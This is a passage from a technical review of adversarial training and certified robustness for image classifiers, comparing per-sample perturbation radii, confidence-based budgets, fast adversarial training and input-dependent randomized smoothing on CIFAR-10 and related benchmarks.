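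MMA, by contrast, slightly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with d_max at 32/255, but raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 12.3% to 18.9%. Fixed-radius training at 16/255 reached a higher robust accuracy, 22.7%, but its clean accuracy was only 68.9%. MMA was also much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 88.6% to 84.4%.

CAT shows by far the largest improvement, but per-sample radii alone do not explain it. In a separate test with a smaller network, Cheng and colleagues tried the radii and the softened labels individually and together. Only the combination significantly improved robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training.

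### When the model's boundary stands in for the true one

All three methods use the model's mistakes to set each image's radius. If attacks on an image succeed at a small radius, its radius stays small and the model trains little on larger changes to it. The image may therefore remain easy to attack. It may really lie close to another class, or the model may have learned it badly, and the attack's success doesn't show which.

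Balaji and colleagues argue that many of the small radii are justified. In one example, an image within a radius of 8 of a bird image looks like a deer. They also show that images with small radii tend to look ambiguous, while those with large radii clearly belong to one class. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers did not ask a panel of people to label the images.

The distances Yang and colleagues measured show that neighbourhoods with different labels do not overlap at 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 training set, which makes the small radii look less necessary. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that current training methods fail to find good decision boundaries. But these distances cannot rule out the deer in Balaji and colleagues' example because it, like the handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues, is not in the training set.

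Ding and colleagues reply most directly to the criticism. They tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that 37.8% were below 0.05 after fixed-radius training at 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max at 3.0. Fixed-radius training left more of the hard images with very small margins, although it aimed for the same robustness on every image.

This is good evidence that a small radius doesn't necessarily keep an image hard, at least in MMA. Each MMA update is meant to push the boundary outwards, so the radius can grow as the model improves. The result may not carry over to IAAT, which usually trains at a radius the model already withstands. About 100 of the 500 images still had almost no margin after MMA training, and nobody checked whether those images were ambiguous or the model had failed to learn them.

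The feedback can also make a radius too large. If a model's prediction does not depend on a small detail that distinguishes two classes, attacks that alter the detail fail and the radius grows. Training then makes the model insensitive to larger changes in that detail. CAT's cap limits this problem, and so does d_max in MMA if it is small enough. IAAT has no upper limit. Half the distance to the nearest image of another class would be a natural limit, but on CIFAR-10 it is at least 27/255 for every image and would rarely affect radii that average 11/255.

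### Results under stronger attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and used it to retest published defences, including MMA. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the network of Mądry and colleagues as the fixed-radius comparison.

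| Attack | Fixed radius | MMA |
|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 47.04 | 47.18 |
| PGD with the usual loss, automatic step size | 44.75 | 50.12 |
| PGD aimed at specific wrong classes | 44.28 | 41.74 |
| FAB aimed at specific wrong classes | 44.75 | 42.47 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 55.53 |
| All four together (AutoAttack) | 44.04 | 41.44 |

MMA was slightly ahead of the fixed-radius network in the original figures but 2.6 points behind it under AutoAttack. The two versions of PGD gave almost the same result for the fixed-radius network but differed by more than 8 points for MMA. This may be because MMA creates its training examples with an attack that does not aim at a particular class, so the model may have learned to resist that kind of attack better than other kinds. If so, its stored radii were also too large, because the training attack missed closer errors.

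The drop in accuracy varied between models. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, MMA had a robust accuracy of 91.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model that Ding and colleagues trained for Euclidean attacks by only 0.09 percentage points.

A later comparison is less favourable to MMA. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) tested MMA and fixed-radius training on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. MMA scored slightly higher under 20 steps of PGD (57.1% compared with 56.1%) but much lower under AutoAttack (44.5% compared with 51.9%). The paper promotes a rival method, which sets the radii from the model's confidence without a search, but its result agrees with Croce and Hein's.

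These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* is far more robust than the fixed-radius and MMA networks.

Croce and Hein's main comparison includes neither IAAT nor CAT. Balaji and colleagues attacked IAAT with up to 1,000 steps of PGD and found that the last 900 made almost no difference. But extra steps help little if the attack searches in the wrong direction, as the results for MMA show. IAAT's 1.7-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small enough that a stronger attack could easily reverse it, though its gain in clean accuracy does not depend on the attack.

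There is more reason to doubt the 73.4% for CAT. The same model scored 61.9% under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Cheng and colleagues note that models trained with softened labels tend to resist PGD better than they resist that attack. A second version of CAT, with a modified loss, scored 71.7% under it, but the comparison includes no attack aimed at specific wrong classes. Cheng and colleagues also report that CAT's accuracy became quite flat as the test radius grew. Robust accuracy normally keeps falling, as MMA's did from 47.2% at 8/255 to 18.9% at 16/255. A flat curve may mean that the attack was missing errors.

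Cheng and colleagues tested CAT against PGD with up to 500 steps, which lowered accuracy by only about 2%. CAT also resisted attacks made with other models well. A related method, bilateral adversarial training, also alters the labels during training. Two of its models had reported robust accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9%, which fell to 29.4% and 26.9% under AutoAttack.

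## Setting each radius from the model's confidence or a second network

Attacking every image to find its radius takes time. It is faster to calculate the radius from the class probabilities that the model already produces, or to train a second network to set it. These radii, like those found by search, depend on what the model has learned, which may be wrong.

### A calibration network with a growing margin

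*One Size Does NOT Fit All* (Yang and Xu, 2022) proposes using a second classifier, the calibration network, to detect when an attack has changed an image too much. This network shares the main network's features but trains only on unaltered images, while the main network trains on attacked ones. The design is meant to measure each attack against the boundary that ordinary training would produce. However, the two networks are not fully separate, because adversarial training still shapes the features they share.

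After each attack, the calibration network classifies the altered image. Let s be its highest class probability minus the probability of the correct class. If the correct class still ranks first, s is 0. The radius for the next epoch is

εᵢ(new) = min( 8/255, (ρ/s) · εᵢ )

where the margin ρ is the lead that a wrong class may have. Before calculating the probabilities, Yang and Xu divide the class scores by 2 to make them less extreme. With two classes, this turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%.

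If an image has a radius of 8/255 and a wrong class leads by 0.4, a margin of ρ = 0.05 reduces the radius to 1/255, while ρ = 0.3 reduces it only to 6/255. Yang and Xu found that a larger margin improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so they start at 0.05 and raise the margin to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90.

The radius can change sharply. If the attack at 1/255 leaves the correct class in first place, s is 0 and the radius jumps back to 8/255. Yang and Xu also tried a linear rule, (1 − s + ρ) · 8/255, which would give 5.2/255 at s = 0.4 and ρ = 0.05, and a rule with five preset radii, but the original rule performed best.

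The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, in percent. Robust accuracy is at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, fixed radius | 84.7 | 47.8 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, calibrated radii | 88.3 | 48.9 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, fixed radius | 82.0 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, calibrated radii | 83.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
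| SVHN | PGD, fixed radius | 92.7 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| SVHN | PGD, calibrated radii | 93.8 | 56.2 | 52.3 |

The method mainly improves clean accuracy, and it adds little computation, requiring one extra classifier and a pass over the unaltered images. But friendly adversarial training, which uses weaker attacks, also reached 88.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 43.3% under AutoAttack.

Two details make the CIFAR-10 figures less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the fixed-radius network scores 49.0% under the same PGD attack, slightly more than the calibrated network. The calibrated network's clean accuracy (88.31%) and FGSM accuracy (64.56%) also exactly match the best results from a search over fixed margins, but those two results came from different margins. A single network trained with a changing margin is unlikely to match both, so the table may combine results from different networks.

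Raising the upper limit from 8/255 to 10/255 increased accuracy under PGD to 51.7% and lowered clean accuracy to 86.9%. Yang and Xu conclude that the most useful adversarial examples for some images lie beyond the usual radius.

They also try to prove that a fixed radius harms clean accuracy, using two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In their proof, robust training ignores the shape of the classes and puts the boundary at right angles to the line between the class centres. With centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and variances of 1 and 9, this would lower accuracy from 85% to 74%. But the result does not depend on the radius, so it can't hold in general. At a radius close to zero, robust training is almost the same as ordinary training, so it should find almost the same boundary.

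### Weighting the radius by the probability margin

The vulnerability-aware budget of Fakorede and colleagues needs no second network. For each image, it uses the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Calling this difference m, the radius is

εᵢ = (8/255) · exp(αm)

The difference runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong class, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. At α = 0.58, the value used for CIFAR-10, the radius can range from 4.5/255 to 14.3/255 and is largest for confident, correct predictions.

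A second version replaces m with a measure of how far the other probabilities are from that of the correct class:

√( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / C )

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and C is the number of classes. This quantity is never negative, so no radius is below 8/255. Fakorede and colleagues intended more vulnerable images to get smaller radii, but with ten classes and α = 0.62, an image gets 9.7/255 if the model assigns probability 1 to a wrong class and only 8/255 if it assigns all classes equal probability.

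They argue that an attack of fixed size raises the loss less on images the model already classifies well, so these images need larger changes to be useful in training. The proof assumes that an image with a higher loss always has a larger input gradient. This is not necessarily true, because the gradient also depends on how quickly the class scores change around each image.

Training starts with 80 epochs at a fixed radius of 4/255, followed by 30 with the per-sample radii. The formula itself adds very little computation, since it needs only the model's predictions for the unaltered images. Results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 show the effect of the warm-up separately from that of the formula:

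| Training | Possible radii (/255) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 8 | 86.2 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
| α = 0.58, no warm-up | 4.5–14.3 | 84.4 | 58.7 | 53.9 |
| Warm-up, then α = 0.1 | 7.2–8.8 | 88.9 | 56.3 | 51.7 |
| Warm-up, then α = 0.58 | 4.5–14.3 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 54.2 |
| Warm-up, then α = 1.2 | 2.4–26.6 | 83.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 |

At α = 0.1, the radii are almost equal, so the high clean accuracy there comes mostly from the warm-up. Raising α to 0.58 raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. A larger fixed radius often has a similar effect, and the formula raises the average radius whenever most predictions are correct. Training at a fixed 10/255 or 12/255 after the same warm-up would show whether it matters which images get the larger radii.

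With a ResNet-18, the margin formula also raised accuracy under AutoAttack on other datasets, from 45.9% to 49.7% on SVHN and from 17.9% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 48.8% to 51.2%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Per-sample radii may matter more in fast (single-step) adversarial training, which can suddenly fail. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within one epoch. It is easy to miss because clean accuracy does not fall and accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

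Teymourian and colleagues trace the failure to a loss surface that bends sharply between the original image and the altered one. They detect the bending by comparing the direction of the input gradient before and after the attack step. If the surface is nearly flat or slopes evenly, the two directions agree. In one CIFAR-10 run, the agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Training already calculates almost everything this check needs, so the check adds very little computation.

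Existing remedies include starting the attack from a random point, penalising curvature in the loss surface and adapting the step size. Teymourian and colleagues' method shortens the steps when the gradients disagree, but it does so for the whole batch rather than setting a radius for each image.

### Ranking the images in each batch

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which images trigger the collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 and divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class. They raised the radius of one group to 16/255 and kept the others at 8/255. Training remained stable when the most confident group had the larger radius, but was prone to collapse when the least confident group had it.

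In a finer test with 32 groups, they lowered the radius to 4/255 only for the four least confident images in each batch. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

Most of the least confident images are ones the model gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, under a strong attack, the model learns to recognise the perturbation instead of the image. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, which therefore contains a clue to the label. The group tests identify which images cause the failure and fit this explanation, but they don't measure what the model has learned from those images.

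Their method gives each image a rank r, from 1 for the least confident in the batch to 128 for the most confident, and sets

εᵢ = 8/255 + (2/255) · ( tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) )

The tanh function switches from −1 to 1 within a few ranks. About eight images at the bottom therefore get 4/255, about eight at the top get 12/255, and nearly all the others keep 8/255. (The paper describes the ranking as descending, but the formula matches its stated aim only if the rank rises with confidence.)

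The method also changes the label when the model misclassifies the attacked image. It gives more weight to the correct class and a negative weight to the most likely wrong class. For example, if the softened label gives 0.82 to the correct class and 0.02 to each of nine others, and the model classifies 60% of the batch correctly, the new weights are 1.14 for the correct class and −0.08 for the most likely wrong one. If the dataset's label is wrong, this change reinforces the error.

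Another term in the loss penalises differences between the model's predictions at the start and end of the attack. It counts most for misclassified images with small radii.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials of ‘Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training’* (2026), assigned the same set of radii to images at random to test whether it matters which image gets which radius. Morgan's experiments lacked this control.

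| Placement of radii | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence rank | 82.7 | 59.6 | 48.1 | No |
| At random, three runs | 68.5–70.2 | 46.5–47.7 | 40.9–41.7 | In every run |
| Rising linearly from 4/255 to 12/255 | 84.8 | 57.5 | 47.4 | No |

The scores for random placement are far above zero, presumably because they come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. The difference is large enough to show that placement matters, but random placement gives some low-confidence images a radius of 12/255, which had already proved dangerous in the group tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence that badly placed radii do harm than that per-sample radii are better than a fixed one.

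The comparison with a fixed radius is much closer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the radius rule but kept the other two components, clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7% and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 60.4% to 59.5%. The fixed-radius version also avoided catastrophic overfitting, so training in this setup did not need the ranking to prevent it, although the ranking made larger radii safe to use.

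The whole method is also not clearly more robust than earlier ones. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD is 59.6%, compared with 55.6% for TDAT, the fast method it builds on, but under AutoAttack the two score 48.08% and 48.06%. Results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are similar, with AutoAttack scores within about 0.2 points of TDAT's.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the part of AutoAttack that tries every wrong class in turn, which they say is a common problem for fast methods. Their label rule probably contributes, since it suppresses only the most likely wrong class. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points but raised it by 1.0 under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

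The method is fast to train, though. Training on CIFAR-10 took 36 minutes, compared with 30 for FGSM with random starts and 120 for MART, which uses ten attack steps.

### Networks that choose the attack

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network, called the strategy network, that takes each image as input and selects the radius, step size and number of steps for PGD. Training updates the classifier to lower its loss on the resulting images and the strategy network to raise that loss.

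With no other goal, the strategy network could choose the largest radius available. Jia and colleagues therefore also reward it if one training step on the attacked image makes the classifier more accurate on the original image and on a standard PGD attack at 8/255. Gradients cannot pass through the number of attack steps because it is a discrete choice, so the strategy network learns by trial and error, using the REINFORCE algorithm from reinforcement learning. Testing each choice requires an extra model update and another attack, so the method loses much of its speed advantage over a search.

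Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their method that also perturbs the classifier's weights during training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 82.9% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under AutoAttack, the latter higher than their method without weight perturbation. The comparison does not show how much the strategy network contributes to these results.

Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, use a small network to set each image's radius from three measures of how uncertain or sensitive the classifier is. Their objective, as written, is flawed because it trains both the classifier and the small network to lower the loss under attack, and the small network can do this most easily by giving every image the smallest allowed radius. Jia and colleagues avoid this by training their two networks with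 opposing objectives.

Other methods also change the radius during training. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) controls how far each adversarial example crosses the decision boundary, within an overall limit that can rise linearly from 0 to 8/255. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026) argues against using the same radius throughout training or for networks of different capacities.

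### Two images under five rules

Most of these rules give larger radii to confidently classified images, but one from 2025 does the opposite. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, set the radius to

εᵢ = ε_min + λσ

where σ is a weighted average of three quantities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the batch. They are the length of the input gradient, the entropy of the class probabilities, and the variation in predictions when parts of the network are randomly switched off. All three tend to be high for uncertain images, which therefore get the largest radii. Measuring the variation takes three extra passes through the network.

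The next table compares the rules on two images from a ten-class dataset. For the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 95% and the runner-up 3%. For the second, it gives the correct class 30% and a wrong class 50%. For both images, the other eight classes share the remaining probability equally.

Some rules need further assumptions. In a batch of 128, the first image has rank 125 and the second has rank 5. For the calibration rule, both radii start at 8/255 and ρ is 0.3. After the attack, the correct class still leads for the first image, but a wrong class leads by 0.4 for the second. For dynamic epsilon scheduling, σ is 0.1 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, and the radius can range from 4/255 to 12/255.

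| Rule | Confident image (/255) | Unconfident image (/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration network | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Probability margin, α = 0.58 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| Spread of probabilities, α = 0.62 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Rank within the batch | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Dynamic epsilon scheduling | 4.8 | 11.2 |

The first four give the larger radius to the same image, but the size of that radius differs among them. The rank rule also depends on the rest of the batch. If the model were more confident on 20 other images than on the first one, the first image's radius would be 8/255.

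Dynamic epsilon scheduling is based on the idea that a model needs the most training where it is weakest. Zhao and colleagues found evidence against this in single-step training, where large radii on uncertain images caused collapse. Such radii may be less harmful in multi-step training.

Mitkiy and colleagues report 85.0% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 83.2% and 44.8% for a fixed radius. These results deserve little weight because their baselines differ widely from those Fakorede and colleagues trained with the same architecture. Under AutoAttack, their fixed-radius network scores 7 points lower than Fakorede and colleagues' and their MMA network scores 6 points higher. Mitkiy and colleagues also cite the wrong authors for the papers on MMA and instance adaptive training.

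### What confidence reveals about distance

Confidence alone does not determine the distance to the model's decision boundary. With two classes, probabilities of 95% and 5% correspond to a score difference of ln 19, or about 2.9. DeepFool's linear approximation estimates the distance by dividing this difference by the rate at which it changes with the input. For the same confidence, the estimated distance is 0.29 if that rate is 10 per unit of distance, but 0.029 if it is 100.

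Confidence can also change while the boundary stays the same. Doubling all the scores of a two-class model turns a probability of 75% into 90% without changing any prediction. Under the margin formula, the image's radius would grow from 10.7/255 to 12.7/255. For two classes, ranking avoids this problem because doubling the scores preserves the order.

A model's confidence also does not reliably show how far an image is from the true class boundary. The model may be unsure because an image is ambiguous, mislabelled, or rare but clear. Its probabilities do not distinguish these cases, although perhaps only the clear image should have a larger radius.

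High confidence can also be misleading. If a model is overly robust, like the MNIST networks of Tramèr and colleagues, and also confident, these rules enlarge the radius and reinforce the model's mistakes.

Human labellers would need to check the largest radii in the table, around 14/255, because some altered CIFAR-10 images have no clear label even at 8/255.

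## Measuring and certifying robustness when the radius varies

A model may train with a radius of 4/255 around one image and 14/255 around another, but researchers usually test it at 8/255 on both. If a perturbation within 8/255 can change the first image's true class, the test can count a correct change of label as an error. On the second image, the test doesn't measure whether the model resists perturbations between 8/255 and 14/255.

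### Three measures on the same five points

Suppose each input is a single number and there are five test points, with class A at 0, 13 and 19 and class B at 1 and 7. One model has decision boundaries at 0.5 and 10 and predicts B between them. Another has one boundary at 8.2 and predicts B below it, so it misclassifies the point at 0. For each model, the table shows the smallest change that causes an error at each point. It also gives each point's radius under Chowdhury and Urner's rule at c = 1/2, which is half the distance to the nearest point of the other class.

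| Data point | Label | Radius at c = 1/2 | Smallest change, two-boundary model | Smallest change, one-boundary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (already wrong) |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| 7 | B | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 13 | A | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 19 | A | 6 | 9 | 10.8 |

Which model has the higher robust accuracy depends on the fixed radius used. At a radius of 0.4, the two-boundary model scores 100% and the one-boundary model 80%. At a radius of 1, they score 60% and 80%. The points at 0 and 1 are too close together for any model to be robust on both at that radius, so the one-boundary model, which misclassifies one of them, scores higher than the two-boundary model, which classifies both correctly. At a radius of 2, both models score 60%.

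Reporting the whole distribution of smallest successful changes avoids having to choose a radius, and smallest-change attacks such as FAB can estimate it. But a model that takes a larger change to fool is not always better. The one-boundary model has the higher median, 4.8 compared with 3, and an attack has to move the B at 1 by 7.2 to change its prediction. The model is this stable only because it gives the A at 0 the same label as the B at 1.

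The adaptive robust loss compares each smallest change with the point's own radius. It is 0 for the two-boundary model. The one-boundary model fails at 0, where it is wrong from the start, and at 7, where a change of 1.2 is enough although the radius is 3. Its loss is therefore 0.4. (The balls exclude their surfaces, so a boundary exactly at the radius does not count as a failure.)

This ranking depends on c. At c = 2/3, the value Chowdhury and Urner used for training, the loss is 0.8 for the two-boundary model and still 0.4 for the other. A fair comparison also needs the same test radii for every model. If each model were tested with the radii from its own training, a model could score well just because its radii were small.

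### The ideal loss and its substitute

Chowdhury and Urner define the ideal loss by comparing a classifier h with the Bayes classifier. Let B(x) be the largest ball around x in which h predicts a single label, and let B*(x) be the same for the Bayes classifier. For a data point x with label y, the ideal loss is

ℓ(h, x, y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y or B*(x) is not contained in B(x), and 0 otherwise

The Bayes classifier is unknown, so the empirical version replaces B*(x) with the ball from the c-adaptive expansion. This version is the share of data points whose ball contains an input that h mislabels.

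The ideal and empirical losses can differ. Suppose the true class boundaries in the example are at 0.3 and 12. The Bayes classifier's balls around the five points then have radii of 0.3, 0.7, 5, 1 and 7. The two-boundary model's radii are too small for the points at 1 and 7, so its average ideal loss is 0.4, the same as the one-boundary model's. The two-boundary model's empirical loss was 0 because its boundaries lie exactly halfway between the data points, where the rule at c = 1/2 assumes they should be.

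### Why random points are not enough

Chowdhury and Urner test a model at ten random points in each ball. This can show that the model fails but not that it is robust, because all ten points may miss a small region of errors.

The problem is much worse in high dimensions. Suppose a flat decision boundary cuts through a ball at a distance of a tenth of the radius from the centre. In two dimensions, about 44% of the ball lies beyond the boundary, and ten random points all miss that part only 0.3% of the time. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, only about one part in 70 million lies beyond it. Ten random points will almost certainly all miss that part, although an attack needs just a tenth of the allowed change to cause an error.

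A stronger test would run PGD or a smallest-change attack inside each point's ball. Each successful attack proves that the model fails at that point, so the fraction of points broken is a lower bound on the adaptive loss. An upper bound requires proofs that no attack within the radius can succeed. If attacks break 30 of 100 points within their radii and another 50 are proven robust, the loss is between 0.30 and 0.50.

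### What public benchmarks measure

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for every image. Research in 2026 still follows this convention, including most of the tests by Teymourian and colleagues.

Models trained with per-sample radii can enter the ranking because Croce and colleagues do not restrict how a model is trained. They do require that it generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation when it classifies an input. Their list from about 2022 includes MMA, whose robust accuracy of 41.44% is the lowest of the 53 defended models, compared with 66.56% for the highest-ranked model.

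The single radius does not fully explain MMA's low rank, since AutoAttack revealed real weaknesses in MMA and the leader uses a much larger network. But the ranking leaves out MMA's main advantage, its better resistance to changes of 16/255 than a network trained at 8/255.

A benchmark at 8/255 favours methods that concentrate on that radius. Customized adversarial training and the calibration-network method both cap their radii at 8/255, so they do not train on larger perturbations than the benchmark tests. They may still score lower on images whose radius they reduced for good reason.

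Researchers could use existing attacks to test robustness with per-sample radii. AutoAttack, for example, takes one radius per run, so they could sort the test images into groups with similar radii and attack each group separately. They would need to publish the radii for others to reproduce the score.

### One noise level gives many certified radii

Randomized smoothing can prove that a prediction stays the same within some distance of an input. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is usually the same for every input.

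Let p be the probability of the most common answer. If all the other answers together have probability 1 − p, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. One noise level therefore already gives each input its own radius. These are Euclidean distances, and they describe how stable the model is, whether or not its prediction is correct.

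*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) explains the formula. The certificate has to hold for every network that gives the same p at x, including the one most vulnerable to attack. With constant noise, that network has a flat decision boundary at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving x onto the boundary lowers the probability of its original answer to one half.

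p is estimated from a limited number of samples. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is above about 0.99993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify, so accuracy falls.

### Choosing the noise for each input

An image far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise than one close to it. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore choose σ separately for each input. Their method starts from a standard value, calculates how R changes with σ, and adjusts σ in small steps to increase R. It reduced σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

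They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining, and to 50.4% when they also used per-input noise in training. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%. Each figure is the best result from several models and settings.

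But the formula assumes that the noise stays the same when an attacker moves the input. With this method, the altered input gets its own σ, and the prediction for it may be different. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the ordinary certificate invalid.

Súkeník and colleagues give an example in which a network with two input values predicts class 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise always increases R, so the optimisation can reach a certified radius above 50 for class 0. That ball contains the origin, but an optimisation that starts there from σ = 0.25 reduces the noise, and the model predicts class 1.

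Alfarra and colleagues' solution is to store every input the model has classified, together with its prediction and certified ball. If a new input falls inside an old ball but gets a different prediction, the program replaces the new prediction with the old one. If the new input is outside the old ball but its ball overlaps the old one, the program shrinks the new ball. In their experiments, such an overlap never occurred between inputs with different predictions.

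According to Súkeník and colleagues, this repair makes the guarantee depend on which inputs the model processed earlier and in what order. Two phones running the same model could give different predictions for an input inside a ball that one of them had certified, unless they shared their records. An attacker could also influence later predictions by choosing which inputs to submit first.

The absence of conflicts is weak evidence that the radii are right, because test images are far apart. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that radii of 4 or 5 would cause no overlaps among 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. That seems too high, since Kienitz and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 images of different classes only 2.75 apart. Still, on the images they measured, anyone could assign every image a radius of 1.37 without a certificate, and no correct predictions would conflict.

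### How quickly the noise can change

Súkeník and colleagues also found that a certificate can remain valid without stored inputs when σ varies, but only if σ changes very slowly. The limit on how fast it can change becomes stricter as the number of input values d increases.

Suppose the noise is σ₀ at x and a smaller σ₁ at an altered input, and let s = (σ₁/σ₀)². The method cannot certify the altered input if

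ln s + 1 − s < 2 ln(1 − p) / d

The table shows the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that this condition allows.

| Dataset | Input values | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, constant noise gives a certified radius of about 1.5. If σ falls below 0.477 anywhere within that distance, the certificate fails. On ImageNet, a drop of less than 1% is enough to make it fail. The actual requirement is stricter, because these limits apply even when the altered input is right next to the original. A similar limit applies to increases in σ.

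Such small differences matter because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the length of noise with σ = 0.5 averages 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.475, the average is 26.3. A network that predicted one class for noisy copies more than 27 from x and another class for closer ones would give different answers at the two noise levels, even if the attacker had not moved x. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but the certificate has to hold for every network with the same p.

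The practical condition is a limit r on how quickly σ can change with distance:

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

At r = 0.01, σ can change by about 1% per unit of distance. The certified radius is the largest R at which the worst-case network still gives the original answer when σ changes as fast as the limit allows in either direction. For the same σ and p at x, this radius is never larger than the one for constant noise, so any benefit has to come from using a more suitable σ at x.

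Súkeník and colleagues use more noise where data are sparse:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp( r · (D(x) − m) )

Here D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training points, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. The reasoning is that isolated points tend to be far from the decision boundary and dense clusters tend to be close to it. However, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks succeed more often on images far from the training data.

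On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the rule improved on constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by making the cutoff at large radii less abrupt. It was generally worse at σ = 0.5. None of the differences in clean accuracy were statistically significant. The calculation was too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

They had better results on synthetic data that they designed to suit the rule. In two dimensions, clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.0% with a lower base noise level, but in 400 dimensions it stayed at 62.3%. For images, they suggest looking for a distance measure that better reflects what the images show.

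### Noise that changes only outside the ball

A later method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), lets σ change a lot between images but keeps it constant around each one. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that a certificate is valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Their result is compatible with the limit Súkeník and colleagues found, which applies only where two inputs have different noise levels.

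One method uses two smoothed classifiers. The first selects a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and the second uses that level to classify the image. Each step has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the choice of noise level is certified to stay the same up to a radius of 0.8 and the prediction up to 1.2, the final radius is 0.8. The chance of an error in the final certificate is at most the sum of the chances for the two steps.

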